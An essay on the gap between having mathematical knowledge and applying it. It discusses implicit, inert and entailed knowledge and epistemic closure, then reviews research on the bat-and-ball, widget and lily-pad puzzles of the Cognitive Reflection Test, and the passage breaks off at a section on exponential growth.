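# Implicit and explicit mathematical knowledge: having a solution and failing to apply it

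## What it means to have a solution without using it

A person can know all the mathematics a problem needs and still get it wrong. Philosophers, logicians and psychologists discuss such cases in terms of implicit and explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what someone can state or act on when needed. Implicit knowledge is what someone has in some weaker sense, and writers in these fields mean rather different things by that.

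Suppose a woman learned at school that a whole number is divisible by 3 whenever the sum of its digits is. She also knows that 5 + 7 = 12, that 12 is divisible by 3, and that a prime is a number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. If asked for a prime between 50 and 60, she may well say 57, which looks prime. But its digits add up to 12, so it is divisible by 3 (57 = 3 × 19) and therefore not prime. She learned each fact used in this argument years ago but has never combined them.

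Before anyone points out that 57 is not prime, a person might already know it in at least three ways, and she might know it in one of these ways but not another.

### Three senses of "implicit"

In the broadest sense, people implicitly know whatever follows from what they explicitly know. The woman implicitly knows that 57 is not prime because it follows from the digit rule and some small sums, and we can establish this without examining her psychology. Logicians find this notion useful. Van Benthem (2016) remarks in *Implicit and Explicit Stances in Logic* that few people now accept the original 1960s logic of knowledge as an analysis of knowledge in the philosopher's sense, but that it fits the information available to an agent very well.

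But on this account, people would know far more than they do. Peano's axioms are a short list of assumptions about the whole numbers, from which much of arithmetic follows. Perner and Dienes (1999), in *Deconstructing RTK*, deny that a mathematician who knows the axioms implicitly knows all the mathematics they entail. It is hard to disagree, since otherwise a student who had memorised the list would implicitly know the answer to every open question that the axioms settle.

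The psychologists Perner and Dienes use "implicit" differently, for knowledge that guides what a person does although she cannot put it into words or does not realise that she has it. Their theory starts from representations, which are internal states that are about something in the surroundings and govern how the organism deals with it. If the state varies with some difference in the surroundings, the organism represents that difference explicitly. Whatever else has to hold for the state to mean what it does remains implicit. Their example is a creature that can only tell cats from lions. When a cat walks in, the creature's mind goes into its "cat" state, which explicitly represents the animal as a cat rather than a lion. It remains implicit that there is a particular animal here and that it is real, because nothing inside the creature marks these facts, though its behaviour would make no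 sense without them.

Knowledge can become explicit gradually. According to Dienes in *The role of implicit and explicit knowledge in understanding mathematics*, it is fully explicit when people represent it as knowledge that they have. Before that point, they can repeatedly answer correctly while believing that they are guessing. Dienes takes one example from his grandfather, who wrote about teaching mathematics. Children who had seen enough of a sequence could predict its next item while claiming only to guess. In a more familiar example, native English speakers use "the" and "a" correctly, but most could not state the rule.

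Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that, on this theory, only explicit knowledge can have effects. Perner and Dienes replied that implicit knowledge does have effects, but fewer than explicit knowledge because it involves fewer internal distinctions. This may answer the objection only in part. By their own account, the implicit part plays its causal role in the surroundings (a real cat set off the "cat" state), so a critic could still say that it does nothing in the head. For mathematical cases, this dispute matters less than what both sides accept, that a theory of implicit knowledge should allow it to have effects.

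That requirement separates action-guiding knowledge from mere entailment. Dienes imagines a child who learns a game about a father, a daughter and a son, whose interactions happen to have the same structure as the symmetries of a cube. In one sense the cube's symmetries are implicit in what the child knows. But the child has no knowledge of the cube at all, conscious or unconscious. What the child knows is about the family. (Strictly, facts about the cube do not even follow from facts about the family until someone adds that the two share a structure, and noticing that is most of the work.)

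In *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, Ball and Blome-Tillmann draw a similar distinction with two examples. In one, a speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in the room and concludes that he has enough. He counted one person twice, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he has enough. They explain this by saying that his conclusion rests on a tacit belief that there are 53 people, give or take a few.

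In the other story, Sam draws balls from a bag and puts each one back. Suppose a run of n red balls is the shortest that would let her know the next will be red. Sam has drawn n − 1 red balls in a row. She also knows that a colleague drew a red ball from the same bag that morning, which would bring the total to n, but she has momentarily forgotten it. Ball and Blome-Tillmann hold that Sam does not know that the next ball will be red. She could recall the extra draw and make the inference, but she doesn't, and a premise she doesn't use can't support her conclusion.

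Sam's forgotten draw is close to what educational psychologists call inert knowledge, which people can state when asked but do not use on a problem that needs it. The term goes back to the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who warned in *The Aims of Education* (1929) against "inert ideas", which the mind merely takes in without their "being utilised, or tested, or thrown into fresh combinations". The book made the phrase famous, but Reed Stevens notes that Whitehead had developed the idea in a 1916 talk to British mathematicians and mathematics teachers. Whitehead observed that a teacher can always drill a class from a textbook until every child can solve a quadratic equation, and he asked what the point was if the equation connected with nothing else the children knew or did. He called preventing this inertness "the central problem of all education". His complaint was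 about schooling cut off from life in general, and later writers narrowed it. David Perkins, quoted in Effectiviology's *Inert Knowledge*, described knowledge that comes out only for "a quiz or a direct prompt".

It is a little odd to call inert knowledge implicit, because it fits the definition of explicit knowledge in *Knowledge, Implicit vs Explicit*, which is whatever suitable inquiry or prompting can elicit and the subject can express in words. The disagreement is about which occasion counts. The woman with the digit rule has it when she is asked how to tell whether 3 divides a number, but not when she is shown the number 57.

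So her case involves two of the senses. The digit rule is inert knowledge, because she can recite it but did not use it. The fact that 57 is not prime is merely entailed by what she knows. None of her knowledge here is action-guiding in Perner and Dienes's sense. For that, she would have to reliably pass over 51, 57 and 87 when looking for primes, and say that she is only going by feel.

### Two claims about what follows from knowledge

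Logicians would put the question about 57 in terms of deductive closure. A body of knowledge is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows logically from it. Write Kφ for "she knows that φ" and φ → ψ for "if φ, then ψ". The usual principle is then:

if K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ.

In words, if she knows one thing and knows that a second follows from it, then she knows the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives a harmless example: someone who knows that grass is green, and knows that this entails that grass is green or the sky is blue, knows that grass is green or the sky is blue. Van Benthem lists the principle under two names, "closure" and "omniscience". The second name fits because the formula includes no step in which she draws the conclusion.

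The woman seems to be a counterexample to the formula when φ is "3 divides the sum of the digits of 57" and ψ is "3 divides 57". But a defender of the formula can reply that she knows the general rule and has never formed the thought "if φ, then ψ" about 57. In that case she does not know the conditional, so the formula does not apply. The defender can make the same reply at every step of the deduction. Asking her whether she accepts the conditional won't settle the matter, since the question draws her attention to what she had not considered.

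The further assumption that she knows every logical truth closes the way out. It is a logical truth that the general rule implies its own instance for 57, so on this assumption she knows that it does. By the formula, she then knows the instance, and likewise each later step up to the conclusion. Together, the formula and this assumption give logical omniscience, which means that agents know everything their knowledge entails. Standard formal models of knowledge, which use possible worlds, build in both. The woman's case refutes the combination and is strong evidence, though not proof, against the formula alone.

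The woman's case does not threaten a weaker claim about what people can come to know by deduction. The two claims are easy to confuse, as successive versions of one encyclopedia entry show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001) defined closure, roughly, as the claim that we know anything that follows from what we know. A later version says that we know a claim when we recognise that it follows from what we know and accept it for that reason. The woman's whole problem is that she has not yet recognised that the claim follows from what she knows.

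The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* calls the deductive form of the closure principle "dynamic". If someone knows P, competently deduces Q from it, comes to believe Q in that way and keeps her knowledge of P throughout, then she knows Q. The last condition is needed because deduction takes time, during which she might, for example, forget P or come to doubt it. A counterexample would have to be someone who meets all these conditions and still does not know Q. Some philosophers reject this version of the principle. One of their arguments, which does not rely on oversights about 57, starts from the idea that knowledge has to track the truth.

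The weaker claim is also more limited than it sounds, because it applies only once the deduction is done and doesn't imply that anyone will find it. "She can come to know it" is fair enough for 57, where the deduction takes a few seconds. For a theorem whose shortest proof fills a book, "can" still applies even if finding the proof takes a career of hard work and perhaps a stroke of luck. Even for 57, she has to think of the digit rule before she can apply it, and no closure principle guarantees that she will.

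### Four tests

If someone fails a problem, an observer sees only the failure. It looks the same whether the knowledge was there and unused or was never there. Four tests help to tell these apart:

- Can she state the needed facts when asked for them?
- Can she use them after a bare hint, one that adds no mathematics?
- Does she recognise the right answer when she sees it?
- Can she solve a new instance of the same problem?

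The three senses of "implicit" lead one to expect different results, and so does plain ignorance.

| Test | Merely entailed | Action-guiding, unstated | Inert | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | Yes, the premises | No | Yes | No |
| Bare hint | Depends on the length of the deduction | Little change | Enough | No effect |
| Recognise the answer | If she can check it | Often, perhaps as a "guess" | Yes | Only by checking it another way |
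| New instance | Nothing follows | Yes, in settings like the old ones | Perhaps only with another prompt | No |

The hint best distinguishes inert knowledge from missing knowledge. If she knows the digit rule but hasn't used it, "have another look at 57" should be enough to make her apply it. If she never learned the rule, or any other way to find a factor, the hint should not help. Such a hint also doesn't help when a solution is merely entailed by what someone knows, unless the deduction is short. For example, being told to look again at the axioms doesn't enable anyone to prove a hard theorem.

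She might recite the digit rule perfectly, get the hint, and still be unable to do anything with 57. Renkl (1996), in *Inert Knowledge*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation for such failures. In one, the person has the knowledge but doesn't call on it because she lacks control over her own thinking. In the other, the knowledge itself is deficient. Failing even after the hint points to a deficiency. Perhaps she learned the rule as a sentence and never quite saw what it was for. Dienes would describe Whitehead's quadratics in a similar way. A pupil who thinks of a quadratic equation as something to solve when the teacher sets one has a limited grasp of the concept, because he will miss quadratics everywhere else. On this view, failing to use knowledge is already a partial failure to understand it, and the difference between inert and missing knowledge is a matter of degree.

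These tests are weak when a hint gives away too much. "Try adding the digits" contains no mathematics she doesn't know, but it picks out the relevant fact for her, which is what she had failed to do. Even "are you sure?" is informative, since people mostly ask it about wrong answers. If the question was whether 57 is prime, yes or no, she can switch to the right answer without thinking about the number, so she should have to give a factor or a reason.

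Recognition is the easiest test to pass without already having the solution, because in mathematics it is often much easier to check an answer than to find one. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 3 × 19 is 57, even if they have never heard of the digit rule. Passing shows that a person can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but it is poor evidence that they already had the answer.

Giving her a new number, such as 87, and seeing whether she adds 8 and 7 is a better guide to whether she has the idea in general. This fits Dienes's view that a person understands a concept deeply if she can apply it in novel contexts. But the order of testing matters. If somebody has just explained 57 to her, success with 87 may only show that she learned something a minute ago. Failure is more interesting, because it means even a fresh explanation was not enough. Testing can also change what it measures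 even when nobody explains anything. Dienes reports that in work on artificial grammars, people who began by believing that they were guessing gradually became confident, although nobody told them which of their answers were right.

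## The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, and many of them write it down. The right answer is 5 cents.

School algebra gives the answer quickly. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1 dollars, and together they cost x + (x + 1) = 2x + 1. This equals 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

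Two calculations are enough to show that 10 cents is wrong. If the ball costs $0.10 and the bat costs $1.00, the total is correct, since 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10. But the difference is only 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the bat should cost $1.00 more than the ball. Raising the price of the bat to $1.10 corrects the difference, but the total is then $1.20.

Psychologists call a tempting wrong answer like this one a lure. Here the lure is always twice the right answer. With a total of T and a difference of D, the ball costs (T − D)/2, and people who fall for the lure stop at T − D without halving it.

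Nearly every adult can do both sums, but the puzzle is a less clear example of inert knowledge than this suggests, partly because quite a few people still answer 10 cents after being told that it is wrong.

### The first explanation

The puzzle entered psychology through Kahneman and Frederick's *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), a book chapter on how people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), the text of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman reported that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer. He thought 10 cents was tempting because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size. He wrote that the many students who settled for it had clearly answered without checking.

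This diagnosis came with a general theory of thinking. Fast thinking, which psychologists call System 1, produces impressions automatically and without effort. Slow thinking, or System 2, takes effort and can follow rules. According to Kahneman, people use slow thinking to monitor their fast impressions, but they do it laxly, because they are not used to thinking hard and are usually content with a plausible answer. His work with Amos Tversky had started from a similar observation, that researchers ignored sample size in casual judgments even though they knew the relevant statistical principles well.

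Kahneman drew the same moral from the bat and the ball in his later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In the blog essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), Drossbucket finds this account compelling, at least for this puzzle. Drossbucket got the answer wrong at first and still has to make a conscious effort not to say 10 cents. In a meta-analysis of 118 studies cited in the essay, only 32% of people solved the puzzle.

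Still, Kahneman's "clearly" goes further than his figures. They lump together students who never checked and students who checked badly.

Frederick (2005) provided better evidence in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. He combined the puzzle with two others, about machines that make widgets and lily pads that spread over a lake, to form the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test. Of the 3,428 people who took it, mostly university students, a third got none right and 17% got all three right. Those who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle had often thought of 10 cents first. Frederick found a crossed-out 10 next to a 5 on their papers, and never the other way round. People who answered 10 cents also thought the puzzle was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

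Frederick concluded that noticing the error is enough to solve the problem, since nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents answers 5. But people who avoid 10 cents unaided may simply be better at such problems than people who don't. To test his conclusion, one has to make people who answer 10 cents notice the error and see what they answer then.

### Telling people that they are wrong

Frederick later ran this experiment himself, with Andrew Meyer of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their paper *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (2023) presents 59 new studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on the bat and the ball. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, goes through the main results and quotes the paper at length.

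Meyer and Frederick first tried warnings in five studies with 3,219 participants. In the simplest version, they told people to be careful because many get this problem wrong, which raised the share of right answers from 13% to 23%. The effects of other wordings ranged from a gain of 17 percentage points to a loss of 9. If people had only needed a reason to check their answers, the warnings would be expected to help more.

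In eight further experiments, with 7,766 participants, Meyer and Frederick added a hint that 10 cents is not the answer. People who saw the hint did 17 to 23 points better than people who didn't. In three of these experiments, the same people answered before and after the hint, and they improved by 16 to 22 points. But many participants, and in some samples most, still failed after seeing the hint, so being told that 10 cents is wrong is often not enough to solve the problem.

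Meyer and Frederick divide the people who first answer 10 cents into two groups. The "careless" change their answer to 5 once they hear that 10 is wrong. The "hopeless" are "unable or unwilling to compute the correct response", according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). Someone who is unwilling to compute the answer may still know how, and the hint that 10 is wrong can't distinguish them from someone who is unable to. A blog post on the paper, *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, lists a further group, the "stubborn", who still answer 10 cents after hearing that it is wrong.

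Two other versions included the correct answer. In both, the total was $110 and the difference $100, so the tempting wrong answer was $10 and the right answer was $5. In the first, Meyer and Frederick asked 2,002 people to consider, before responding, whether the answer could be $5. Only 31% then gave that answer, though this was more than double the usual share. Part of the gain was unrelated to the number 5, because right answers also rose, from 13% to 19%, when people were asked to consider $10. In the second version, Meyer and Frederick told 1,001 people that the answer was $5 and asked them to type a 5 in the blank. 77% did so, but according to *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, 18% still answered $10.

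It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of adults can't copy a 5. Meyer and Frederick ran these two versions on Google's consumer surveys, which people fill in to get to something else they want to see, with no penalty for a careless answer. Marginal Revolution would have liked a version with money at stake, in case some people were answering as a joke, but doubts that this explains the results. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that some people took in the prices, did the obvious subtraction and never reached the last two lines. If so, the 23% is a rough measure of how many people in such a survey aren't reading properly, and a similar share of the failures in the other online versions tells us little about anyone's mathematics. Careless reading can't account for all the failures, though, because 69% of people still got the problem wrong when they were shown the right answer and asked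 to think about it.

### A check that accepts near misses

People who get the puzzle wrong can still subtract. *The perks of having second thoughts*, a CUHK Business School article based on an interview with Meyer, describes an experiment that shows this. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. A second group had to work out the prices from the puzzle, and most of them arrived at the same two numbers. Meyer and Frederick then asked both groups whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group thought so, but three-quarters of those who had produced the two prices themselves argued that they did.

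Selection is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. Only people who had just made the mistake could be in the second group, but most people make it, so the first group must have consisted largely of the same sort of people. They had no trouble with 100 − 10 when no answer of their own depended on it.

Meyer and Frederick see several possible explanations. People may hold two contradictory beliefs at once, which would be a problem for formal models of belief. They may be rationalising a choice they have already made, as participants in other reasoning tasks do. Or the calculation they have just done may keep them from noticing the sentence it leaves out.

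In a further experiment, participants took longer and the share of right answers rose from 14% to 57% as Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference between the bat and the ball. The arithmetic may explain why. Someone who gives the lure, T − D, as the price of the ball leaves D for the bat. The difference between the two prices then falls short of the required D by T − D, the same amount as the lure. With a total of $110 and a difference of $100, the prices would be $10 and $100, which differ by $90, close to the required $100. With a difference of $60, they would be $50 and $60, which differ by only $10, far from the required $60.

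Meyer and Frederick therefore suggest that people do check their first answer, but only approximately, and accept it if it comes out about right. This fits an older finding. In 2005 Frederick reported that people do much better when a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. He thought that people compute more when given such numbers, and no doubt they do. But the tempting wrong answer, 24 cents for the bagel, leaves 13 cents for the banana, so even a very rough check would show that the banana comes out cheaper than the bagel.

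If people don't check their answers at all, getting them to slow down should help. Meyer says that time pressure greatly lowers the solution rate but that encouraging people to take extra time has little effect, which he finds "somewhat disappointing". An approximate check could explain the small effect, because people who have already checked their answer and are satisfied with it have no reason to use the extra time.

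### Doubts and quick right answers

Wim De Neys and his colleagues in Paris have criticised the fast-and-slow account on other grounds. The account holds that people's first thoughts about the puzzle are wrong and that those who get it right have corrected themselves. De Neys and his colleagues argue that first thoughts are often better than the account implies, even in people who answer wrongly.

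Participants answer each problem twice, to separate their first thoughts from later ones. They have 8 seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind, while also remembering a pattern of crosses in a grid, which should leave little capacity for careful thought. Then they see the problem again and can take as long as they like. The problems keep the structure of the bat-and-ball problem but change the story. In one, an office has 150 pens and pencils, with 100 more pens than pencils. In the control version, 100 of the 150 items are pens, so subtracting 100 from 150 gives the correct answer.

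Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, also asked people how confident they were. If people who fall for the lure don't sense that anything is wrong, they should be as sure of their answers as they are on the control problems. On average, they were slightly less sure, by 1 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. A related paper, *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, calls it unlikely that people who answer 10 cents have no access at all to the right answer.

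A dip of a few points seems too small to support such a strong conclusion. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* reports that most of Meyer and Frederick's participants who answered $10 were completely certain of it. The two findings are compatible if a minority has real doubts and everybody else has none. Even a person who doubts that the answer is 10 cents can have no idea that it is 5 cents. At most she knows that something is wrong with 10, and this would be a faint form of the action-guiding knowledge that Perner and Dienes describe.

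The claim about quick right answers goes back to *The Smart System 1* (2019), where Bago and De Neys presented seven studies against the idea that sound reasoning requires correcting a fast first thought. Later experiments by Boissin and colleagues show the same pattern. Before any training, people's first answers were right only 5% to 12% of the time. But in three of the four groups, people got more problems right from the start than they did by correcting a wrong first answer.

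Other measurements support the older account. In *Slower is not always better*, a study of response times, people who solved the puzzle took longer than people who gave the lure. Boissin and colleagues themselves cite work in which solvers typically needed over 30 seconds. Frederick's crossed-out 10s also don't fit well with the idea that solvers think of the correct answer first.

Meyer objects that the quick right answers may not be intuitions. He points out that people in the earlier study answered many variants of the puzzle, and that many of the "intuitive" solutions came from later trials. Someone who has worked out the trick on the second problem can apply it to the sixth in a few seconds. Meyer and Frederick want to distinguish this from intuiting the answer.

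The Paris group's findings give the objection some support. In a 2019 study by Raoelison and De Neys, which Boissin and colleagues summarise, a handful of people began by answering wrongly and then, without any explanation, started to get the problems right, after which their first answers were usually right too. This is the process Meyer suspects. On the other side, Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* draws on experiments in which people thought aloud. Byrd found rates of correct but unreflective answers from around 20% to 80%, with the highest on the bat and ball. (He presumably means a share of the correct answers, since far fewer than 80% of people solve it.) He says the dispute is now about how often people get it right without reflecting and by what process, rather than whether they can. He offers his transcripts to anyone who wants to look for equations or shortcuts in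 them.

In a different debate about intuitive reasoning, *Intuitive Logic Revisited* argues that the claim that people intuitively detect what logic requires needs strong evidence, because it goes against most current theories. The outcome of that debate matters less here, because someone who has learned the trick and applies it in four seconds has the solution, whether or not it counts as an intuition.

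### What a short explanation does

The most useful result for telling unused knowledge from missing knowledge comes from training. Boissin and colleagues had people try two or three problems and showed some of them a few lines of explanation after each one. The explanation gave the right answer, the usual wrong answer, and the sums that show why only the right one meets both conditions. It contained no equation or general rule.

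In the second main study, which explained three problems to participants, the share of correct final answers rose by 47 percentage points, from 15%. The share of correct first answers, given under time pressure, rose by 46 points, from 8%. People who had tried the same problems without explanations gained about 6 points on both measures. In the first study, which explained two problems, final answers improved by 34 points and first answers by 30. Most of those who improved no longer needed to correct themselves, since about three-quarters of their correct answers were correct the first time.

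Trained people might have learned only to halve whatever number came to mind. They are unlikely to have done this blindly, since halving would have given wrong answers on the control problems, and people still got nearly all of those right. Boissin and colleagues also tested people on harder problems, such as one in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60, the bat costs $2 more than the two balls, and the question is what one ball costs. If x is the price of one ball, 4x = 0.60 and x is 15 cents. The tempting wrong answer is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30. Trained people gained 27 points on these problems, against 8 for the others, and those who started halving were mainly people whom the training had not helped. The gain was much smaller than on the ordinary problems. Some trained people may have only partly understood the idea, or they may have made mistakes in the extra division.

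Two months later, 34 of the trained participants came back. They had solved 12% of the problems before the training and 66% straight afterwards, and they now solved about half before receiving any reminder. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, repeated the training with 147 French speakers and three kinds of reasoning problem, including the bat and ball. The share of first answers that were right rose from 38% to 83% in the trained group and from 33% to 39% in the other group. These figures pool the three kinds of problem, but the pattern was similar for each. About two-thirds of the participants had met the original puzzle before, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

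The training didn't particularly help with other puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, such as how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if 4 carpenters make 4 chairs in 4 hours. It also didn't help with ordinary word problems about forks and knives.

### Where the solution gets lost

These experiments make it possible to compare four accounts of what goes wrong between reading the puzzle and writing 10 cents.

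Perhaps people misread the sentence as saying that the bat costs $1.00, which would make the ball cost 10 cents. On control problems of this form, about 95% of answers are right. The traditional view is that people make this substitution without noticing. Hoover and Healy (2019), in *The Bat-and-Ball Problem*, argue instead that the error process is conscious. Byrd also concludes from the 2023 paper that people often know they got 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10.

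The distribution of wrong answers is evidence that people do a definite calculation of this sort. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* argues that theorists of fast and slow thinking focus on speed and control but neglect the distribution of errors, and it calls the idea of an unchecked intuition an oversimplification. In the response-time study, 259 answers were the lure and only 15 were any other wrong number. Guesses would vary more, whereas a subtraction gives everyone the same result.

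Misreading probably often causes the mistake, but it doesn't explain why people persist in it. Someone who had only skipped the words "more than the ball" should abandon the answer when asked whether $100 and $10 differ by $100, but three-quarters of those who had given those prices did not.

Another explanation is that people know the algebra but never think of using it. The success of the training supports something like this, because a few lines without any algebra would probably not have enabled half of the participants to solve new problems if they had lacked the mathematics. But they may not have used equations even then, since they could just as well have tried 20, seen that it was too much, and tried a smaller number.

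The third diagnosis, a check that fails, has the best evidence. Meyer and Frederick changed one thing at a time, and the error rate changed as it should if this diagnosis is right. When given the prices, people see that $100 and $10 don't differ by $100, and they drop the lure more often when it is wrong by a wide margin. Kahneman was right that better checking would prevent the error, but he seems to have been wrong that everyone who made it answered without checking.

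The remaining explanation is lack of skill. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that the test requires numerical ability as well as a habit of checking. Researchers had believed that the answer was easy to work out once a person noticed the error. The hint experiments cast doubt on that belief, because many people who know that 10 is wrong still can't find the right number, or won't try. Each of these explanations is probably true of some people.

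### Who had the solution

If the needed facts are the two sums, almost everyone knows them. There is less evidence that people know the algebra. Boissin and colleagues note that any adult with a formal education met such equations at secondary school, but they may not be able to solve them twenty years later. A reader of Sex, Drugs and Economics asked in a comment for success rates on the bare equations x + y = 1.10 and x − y = 1.00, which would be the right way to find out.

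The careless respondents had the solution, since they answered 5 cents after being told only that 10 cents was wrong, which adds no mathematics. A few may have been lucky, because half of the rejected number is a natural second guess and Meyer and Frederick counted the answer without asking for reasons. The rest are a pure case of inert knowledge, and they make up about one person in five, judging by the gain from the hint.

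Recognition is normally the easiest of the four tests, but when a lure is present, failing to recognise the right answer is weak evidence that someone lacks the means to find it. Checking that $5 is right takes only adding 5 to 105 and subtracting 5 from 105. Most of the people Meyer and Frederick asked to consider $5 didn't accept it, and this can't be because the sums were too hard for them. They already had an answer that seemed to fit, so they had little reason to check another one properly.

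The hard cases are people whom a short explanation helped but the hint would not have. There may be many of them, since the gains from training were roughly twice those from the hint, though this is a rough comparison across different samples. They could already do every sum in the explanation, but they couldn't find the pair of prices that meets both conditions, or perhaps couldn't see that 10 cents fails to meet them. It would be generous to say that they had the solution all along. The answer followed from what they knew in two or three steps, and after seeing those steps once or twice they could apply them to pens and pencils and, in many cases, could still repeat them two months later. Before that, they had the parts of a solution but had not put them together. They were much like the woman who knows the digit rule but takes 57 for a prime, except that a second look at the problem would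 not have been enough for them.

In the two studies by Boissin and colleagues, 44% and 32% of the trained group kept answering wrongly to the end. These people come closest to lacking the solution altogether, though an online participant on a modest hourly rate can also fail all four tests out of boredom. In the second study, trained people who still gave a wrong first answer had become much less sure of it. Their confidence was 30 points lower than on the control problems, compared with 5 points lower before the training. They had learned to doubt the obvious answer but still couldn't find a better one in 8 seconds.

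## The lily pads and the half-covered lake

A patch of lily pads on a lake doubles in size every day. If it takes 48 days to cover the whole lake, how long does it take to cover half of it? The right answer is 47 days, and the tempting wrong answer is 24. Because the patch doubles every day, it must have covered half the lake the day before it covered all of it.

This solves the puzzle without a formula, but a formula shows how far off the intuitive answer of 24 days is. Going back one day halves the patch, so on day t it covers 2^(t − 48) of the lake. On day 47 that is 2^(−1), or one half. On day 24 it is 2^(−24), about one part in 17 million. In a lake of one square kilometre, that is about 0.06 square metres, roughly the size of a dinner plate. Even on day 41, a week before the end, the patch covers less than 1% of the lake.

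People who answer 24 halve the time instead of the patch. Halving the time works for anything that grows at a steady rate, so a tap that fills a bath in 12 minutes half-fills it in 6. But a patch that doubles every day grows as much on the last day as in all the days before it. To solve the puzzle, a person has to see that the patch was half as big one day earlier. Anyone who knows what doubling is could work this out. The number 48 hardly matters, since a patch that took 1,000 days to fill the lake would fill half of it on day 999.

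The approximate check that best explains the bat-and-ball errors can't explain why people answer 24. If the patch covered half the lake on day 24, it would cover all of it on day 25, 23 days too early. Even a rough check that used the doubling would expose the mistake. So people who answer 24 either don't check or check something else, perhaps only that 24 is half of 48.

### How the three puzzles compare

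The remaining puzzle in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test is about machines. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting wrong answer is 100 minutes. But each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines working at the same time make 100 widgets in 5 minutes.

The three puzzles are not equally hard, although researchers usually add up the scores as if all of them measured the same tendency to stop and think. In the meta-analysis that Drossbucket cites, 48% of people solved the lily pads, 40% the widgets and 32% the bat and the ball. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports 53%, 55% and 28%. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, found much higher rates among students in Cologne (79%, 72% and 58%), but they paid for right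 answers, and more than a third of the students said they already knew all three puzzles.

*Slower is not always better* gives a fuller comparison, with the answers and response times of 391 British undergraduates who had not seen the test before.

| | Bat and ball | Widgets | Lily pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| Lure | 66% | 53% | 46% |
| Another wrong answer | 4% | 16% | 13% |
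| Median time, right answer | 35 s | 29 s | 28 s |
| Median time, lure | 19 s | 24 s | 25 s |
| Median time, another wrong answer | 27 s | 34 s | 51 s |

If people fell for lures because they were unwilling to think, they should have answered faster than people who got the puzzle right. They clearly did on the bat and the ball, but on the other two puzzles the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Students who answered the lily pads quickly tended to score higher on the whole test, whereas the slower students did so on the bat and the ball. Part of the reason must be the 49 students who gave neither 47 nor 24 for the lily pads. They took by far the longest, so they were evidently trying to calculate something, but they still got the answer wrong.

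*Slower is not always better* suggests that the lily pads are an "insight" problem, one that people solve by seeing the given facts in a different way. This fits the response times fairly well, because a person who thinks of the day before the last has almost nothing left to calculate, and calculating more before then only takes her further from the answer.

People seem to fail the widget puzzle for another reason. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues wrote a version without the lure, in which 60 machines take 100 minutes to make 60 bricks and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 bricks. The answer is 100 minutes, by the same reasoning. 78% of participants solved it, compared with 72% for the original, and the difference could be chance. They also took longer on it, 37 seconds instead of 22. A few of the 78% may have guessed 100 because it appears in the question. If the lure caused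 most of the errors, nearly everyone should have solved the version without it, so most of the failures in this sample probably came from trouble with rates of work. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could not write a version of the lily pad puzzle without the lure, because it would have been trivial.

People also differ in which lures tempt them. Drossbucket, who still struggles with 10 cents, feels no pull from 24 days and had to look up the tempting answer. Drossbucket's explanation is that a mathematical or scientific education trains people's intuitions about ratios and exponential growth, but mostly teaches simultaneous equations as rules to follow. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, which compared groups from students to professors, found that those with less mathematical training made more errors on the lily pads. However, they also made more errors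 on the other two puzzles, and people who are good at puzzles may choose to study more mathematics. The meta-analysis also fits the explanation rather badly, since university students had their biggest advantage over other people on the bat and the ball.

All this makes it doubtful that the three puzzles measure one kind of failure. *Slower is not always better* also reports that the scores on them have low internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because tests with only three questions tend to score low. The response times and the version without the lure are better reasons to treat the puzzles separately.

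### Duckweed and other growing things

A wrong answer about the lily pads might reflect a more general difficulty with exponential growth. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* makes this connection, using the example of a pond that algae cover in 60 days. Research on this difficulty started with a different task, in which people see a series of numbers and predict how it will continue.

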